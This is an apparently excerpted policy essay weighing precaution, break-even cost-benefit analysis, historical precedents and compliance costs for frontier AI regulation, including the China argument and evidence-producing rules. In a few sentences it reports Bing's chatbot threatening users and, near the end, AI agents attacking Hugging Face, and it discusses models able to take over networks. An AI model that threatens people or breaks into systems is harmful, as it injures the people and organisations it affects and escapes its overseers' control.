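In *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein considers how far precaution should go when the probabilities are unknown, and uses AI as an example. One option is the maximin rule, which is to choose the course with the least bad worst outcome. Suppose one choice brings either $100 or a bullet, and another brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, it makes sense to give up the chance of an extra $50. But Sunstein thinks the rule makes most sense when following it means giving up little, and eliminating AI's worst case altogether would mean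 giving up enormous gains in wealth and health.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) uses maximin to defend early AI laws such as California's SB 1047. The argument is stronger for a bill that required safety plans and audits than it would be for a ban. Maximin alone, though, might support a ban even more strongly, so the case for the bill over a ban depends mostly on Sunstein's condition about what people give up.

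### The break-even calculation

Officials who can't estimate a probability can still calculate how high it would have to be to justify a rule. In an invented example, a rule costs $10 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss by a tenth. If that chance is 1% without the rule, the expected loss is $100 billion a year, and the rule prevents $10 billion of it, which equals its cost. If the rule is only half as effective, the chance has to be 2% for it to break even.

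The break-even probability is the cost of the rule divided by the product of the size of the loss and the share of the risk that the rule removes.

| Yearly cost of the rule | Share of the risk removed | Yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10% | 1% |
| $10 billion | 5% | 2% |
| $10 billion | 1% | 10% |
| $100 million | 1% | 0.1% |
| $100 million | 0.1% | 1% |

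Whether a given law would prevent a catastrophe matters as much here as how likely the catastrophe is, but people argue much less about the first question. Halving a rule's effectiveness weakens the case for it as much as halving the probability of catastrophe does. Nobody has measured how far a yearly audit reduces the chance of losing control of a model. A low price doesn't justify a rule by itself, since the $100 million rule in the last row needs the same 1% chance of catastrophe as the $10 billion rule in the first.

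The size of the loss matters just as much. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave the smaller disaster a 62% chance by 2050, which works out to about 4% a year. If that disaster cost exactly $100 billion, a rule that cut its chance by a tenth would be worth about $400 million a year. Only a much larger disaster could justify spending $10 billion.

The method still works when officials know only a range, provided the whole range falls on one side of the break-even point. If experts agreed that the yearly chance of the $10 trillion loss was between 2% and 5%, the first rule in the table would be worth adopting. If they could narrow it only to between 0.01% and 5%, officials could not use the calculation to decide. The range for AI is at least that wide.

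It can also give absurd answers when the loss is enormous. If an agency values human extinction at $10,000 trillion, the first rule breaks even at a yearly chance of 0.001%. By the same reasoning, a government could justify almost any expense to guard against almost any imaginable way the world could end. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, prefers cost-benefit analysis to precaution even for catastrophic risks, but he doesn't trust the numbers alone in such cases and wants agencies to explain their reasoning in words as well.

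Irreversible losses raise a different problem, because a country that wastes $10 billion on an unnecessary rule can repeal it, but nobody would survive extinction to learn from the mistake. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, compares precaution to buying an option: paying now to keep a choice open until you know more. He contrasts "act, then learn" with "wait and learn". A working off switch is an option in this sense, because its owner can decide later whether to use it. But Sunstein also notes that every loss is irreversible in one way, because lost time can't be recovered. For example, repealing a law that delayed a drug doesn't help a patient who died during the delay and whom the drug would have cured.

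### What past caution and past delay cost

Writers on precaution once treated nuclear power and genetically modified crops as model cases for following the maximin rule. Sunstein now calls both examples "badly out of date".

Germany closed several reactors soon after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and the last ones in 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures after Fukushima cost society €3–8 billion a year, mostly because coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity and their smoke killed people. Supporters answer that the closures removed the risk of an accident and avoided more radioactive waste. The economists considered the accident risk and concluded that it would have to be much greater than it appears to be to justify the cost.

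It is harder to say how much caution slowed nuclear power elsewhere. American reactors became far more expensive to build after the mid-1970s, and critics often blame safety rules. A 2020 study by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that those rules explained only part of the increase, and that low productivity on building sites and the cost of engineering and supervision were also major causes.

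In 2000, scientists announced golden rice, which they had genetically modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency. The Philippines didn't approve it for farmers until 2021, and a court there revoked the permit in 2024. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had already lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life because of the delay. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who study agriculture, replied that opponents weren't the main cause of the delay, because breeders were still struggling to produce a variety that yielded enough. Europe's caution about modified crops looks excessive in hindsight, since a 2016 review by the US National Academies found no evidence that eating them was riskier than eating ordinary ones.

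The European Environment Agency's two-volume *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001 and 2013) collects cases in which governments acted too late. One is asbestos, which Britain didn't ban completely until 1999, although a British factory inspector had reported in 1898 that it was harmful. For the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms and judged that only four really were false alarms. One of the four was the swine flu pandemic predicted in 1976, which never came, though the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against it.

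That ratio excludes alarms that hadn't led to regulation and cases that scientists were still arguing about, which kept Hansen and Tickner's count of false alarms low. The agency also chose its main cases because the warnings had proved right. Hardly anyone records ignored warnings that came to nothing, though people write histories of the ones about asbestos. We therefore can't use these volumes to estimate how often a new warning will be correct.

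The most encouraging precedent is a February 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where about 140 people, mostly biologists, discussed moving genes between species. Some of them had already asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments, although nobody had been hurt. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safeguards for experiments they judged more dangerous, and to postpone the riskiest ones. The National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into formal guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them after years of experiments caused no harm. The limits didn't stop the technology from advancing, and in 1978 researchers used bacteria to make human insulin.

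This is Sunstein's "act, then learn" in practice, and those who want early AI rules often cite it. But the biologists mostly depended on public grants, so the National Institutes of Health could enforce its guidelines by withholding money. No government agency has that power over a company that raises billions of dollars from investors and fears that its rival will release a better model next month.

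### What frontier AI laws would cost

Estimates of what AI laws cost often come from people with a position on those laws. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes such rules, estimated that the EU's AI Act would cost €31 billion over five years. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the study behind some of its figures, said the estimate was exaggerated, partly because it assumed companies weren't already doing any of the required work. Most of the cost would have come from rules about uses such as hiring and credit, not frontier models.

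The estimates for frontier laws are much smaller. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, asked several chatbots how many hours a company would need to comply with an early version of New York's RAISE Act. Their estimates for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810. At $150 an hour, the highest estimate comes to about $420,000, less than 0.1% of the $500 million in revenue that now triggers the law's main duties.

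Asking chatbots gives only rough estimates, and the hours leave out lawsuits and the cost of postponing a product. Still, the estimates would have to be enormously wrong for these laws to ruin the companies they cover. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) add in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly promised to do some of the most burdensome work, such as assessing risks. If ten companies each spent $420,000 a year and the law removed only a thousandth of the risk in the illustration above, the law would break even at a yearly risk of about 0.04%.

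The evidence about small firms comes mainly from the EU's privacy law, which took effect in 2018 and applies to almost every business that handles personal data. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared afterward, and that the number of new ones fell by half. This is a serious argument against rules that cover everyone, but much weaker evidence against frontier AI laws, whose main duties fall only on large companies.

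Townhall argues that regulation will mainly hurt start-ups that build apps on language models, but it offers no figures. California and New York put the duties on the model's developer, so those start-ups would suffer only if the developer raised its prices or delayed a release.

Open models are harder to regulate fairly because anyone can download them, and the developer can't monitor or recall a copy that runs on someone else's computer. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned in 2024 that SB 1047 would damage open-source development, partly because of its shutdown requirement. The bill's sponsor amended it so that developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody found out whether developers would have stopped releasing open models anyway, to avoid being sued over what strangers did with them.

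### The argument about China

The cost of regulation to American companies looks larger if the rules also help China. Townhall makes the common argument that American rules won't stop bad actors in China or elsewhere from pushing forward with AI. It also claims that earlier limits on selling technology to China backfired because Chinese companies developed their own and now sell it around the world.

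If a rule moved frontier development from careful American laboratories to careless Chinese ones, it would increase the risk as well as cost money, so its effectiveness in the break-even calculation would be negative.

How plausible it is that regulation would let China catch up depends on how much a rule slows American laboratories. Epoch AI has estimated that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025. The paperwork for the RAISE Act wouldn't use up a noticeable part of that lead. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next model would use about a fifth of it if every other American laboratory did the same. The year or two of delay that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk would use all of it, unless China slowed down too. He therefore needs coordination with authoritarian governments, the last of his three steps, much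 more than people who only want audits do.

China also regulates AI. Casper and colleagues listed 15 measures that would help governments learn about AI's risks, and checked which of them seven governments had adopted by February 2025. China had fully adopted three, including a requirement to register models, and the United States had adopted one. So American companies have not been competing against unregulated Chinese ones. This doesn't show that China worries about losing control of AI, since many of its rules exist to control what people can read.

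The evidence on export controls is mixed. They have pushed Chinese companies to make their own chips, as Townhall says, which can create future competitors. But they can also slow down existing ones. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and that money had never been a problem.

Another reply is that winning the race would be worthless if the winner couldn't control what it had built. People who accept the argument for catastrophic risk find this decisive, but people who think AI is an ordinary technology see losing the race as the main danger. The China argument rarely changes anyone's mind about regulation, because how convincing they find it depends on what they already believe about the risk.

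### Rules that produce evidence

Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, doubts that rules written in advance can prevent harms nobody can foresee. She thinks some harm is inevitable while society learns about AI, and prefers rules for particular uses. Her approach is reasonable for harms a society can survive, but it assumes that people will find out about those harms.

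Legislators who wait for companies to volunteer evidence of harm may wait a long time, because companies often have good reason to keep quiet. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft never published a report explaining why. They also quote legal advice to companies that an engineer's email about a possible danger could later help an opponent in court.

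Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they go about it. A food regulator can ban an ingredient or require a label that lists it. Not knowing whether the ingredient is harmful may be a reason to postpone the ban, but it is also a reason to require the label. Their 15 measures are all of the second kind, such as registering large models, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. If a compute threshold is too low, the result is mainly unnecessary paperwork for some companies.

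They also argue that demanding evidence first can become a reason never to act. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to do nothing about tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They compare that testimony with a 2024 letter in which members of Congress complained that SB 1047 focused too much on hypothetical risks. They criticise a 2024 article by the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and 16 others for asking that risks meet a high standard of evidence before governments commit to strong measures. They found that five of the 17 had business interests that the article didn't disclose.

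The comparison with tobacco is useful but a little unfair. By 1965 researchers had linked smoking to cancer in many large studies, and the tobacco companies were denying that evidence. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. Some people who ask for more evidence are stalling, and others want to know. A legislator can tell them apart by asking whether they would support a law that requires companies to produce it.

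*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the report behind SB 53, called for disclosure and incident reports, as well as legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. Without that protection, a researcher who tries to break a model's safeguards can violate the company's terms of service and lose access or be sued. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, helped lead the work. The report also rejected the idea that only harm that has already happened counts as evidence, on the grounds that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that one would do terrible damage.

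Each of these measures can be done badly. A company that must report its mistakes may stop looking for them. American aviation has dealt with this since 1976 by letting pilots report errors confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and by waiving the penalty for many who report. Independent testers are more trustworthy than a developer's own staff, but less so if the developer chooses them, pays them and decides what they may publish.

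Some proposals tie stricter rules to what a model can do. A law might require a developer to isolate a model and let outsiders monitor its use once independent testers find that the model can take over a simulated company network without help. People who disagree about whether or when that will happen can still agree on what to do if it does. Sceptics give up little by accepting such a rule, because they expect it never to apply.

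Timing is the weakness of this approach. Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack in April 2026, three months before the break-in at Hugging Face, so a rule like this could have applied to Anthropic by then. But most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased OpenAI model. The rule would have covered them only if it required tests during development and someone had run them before July.
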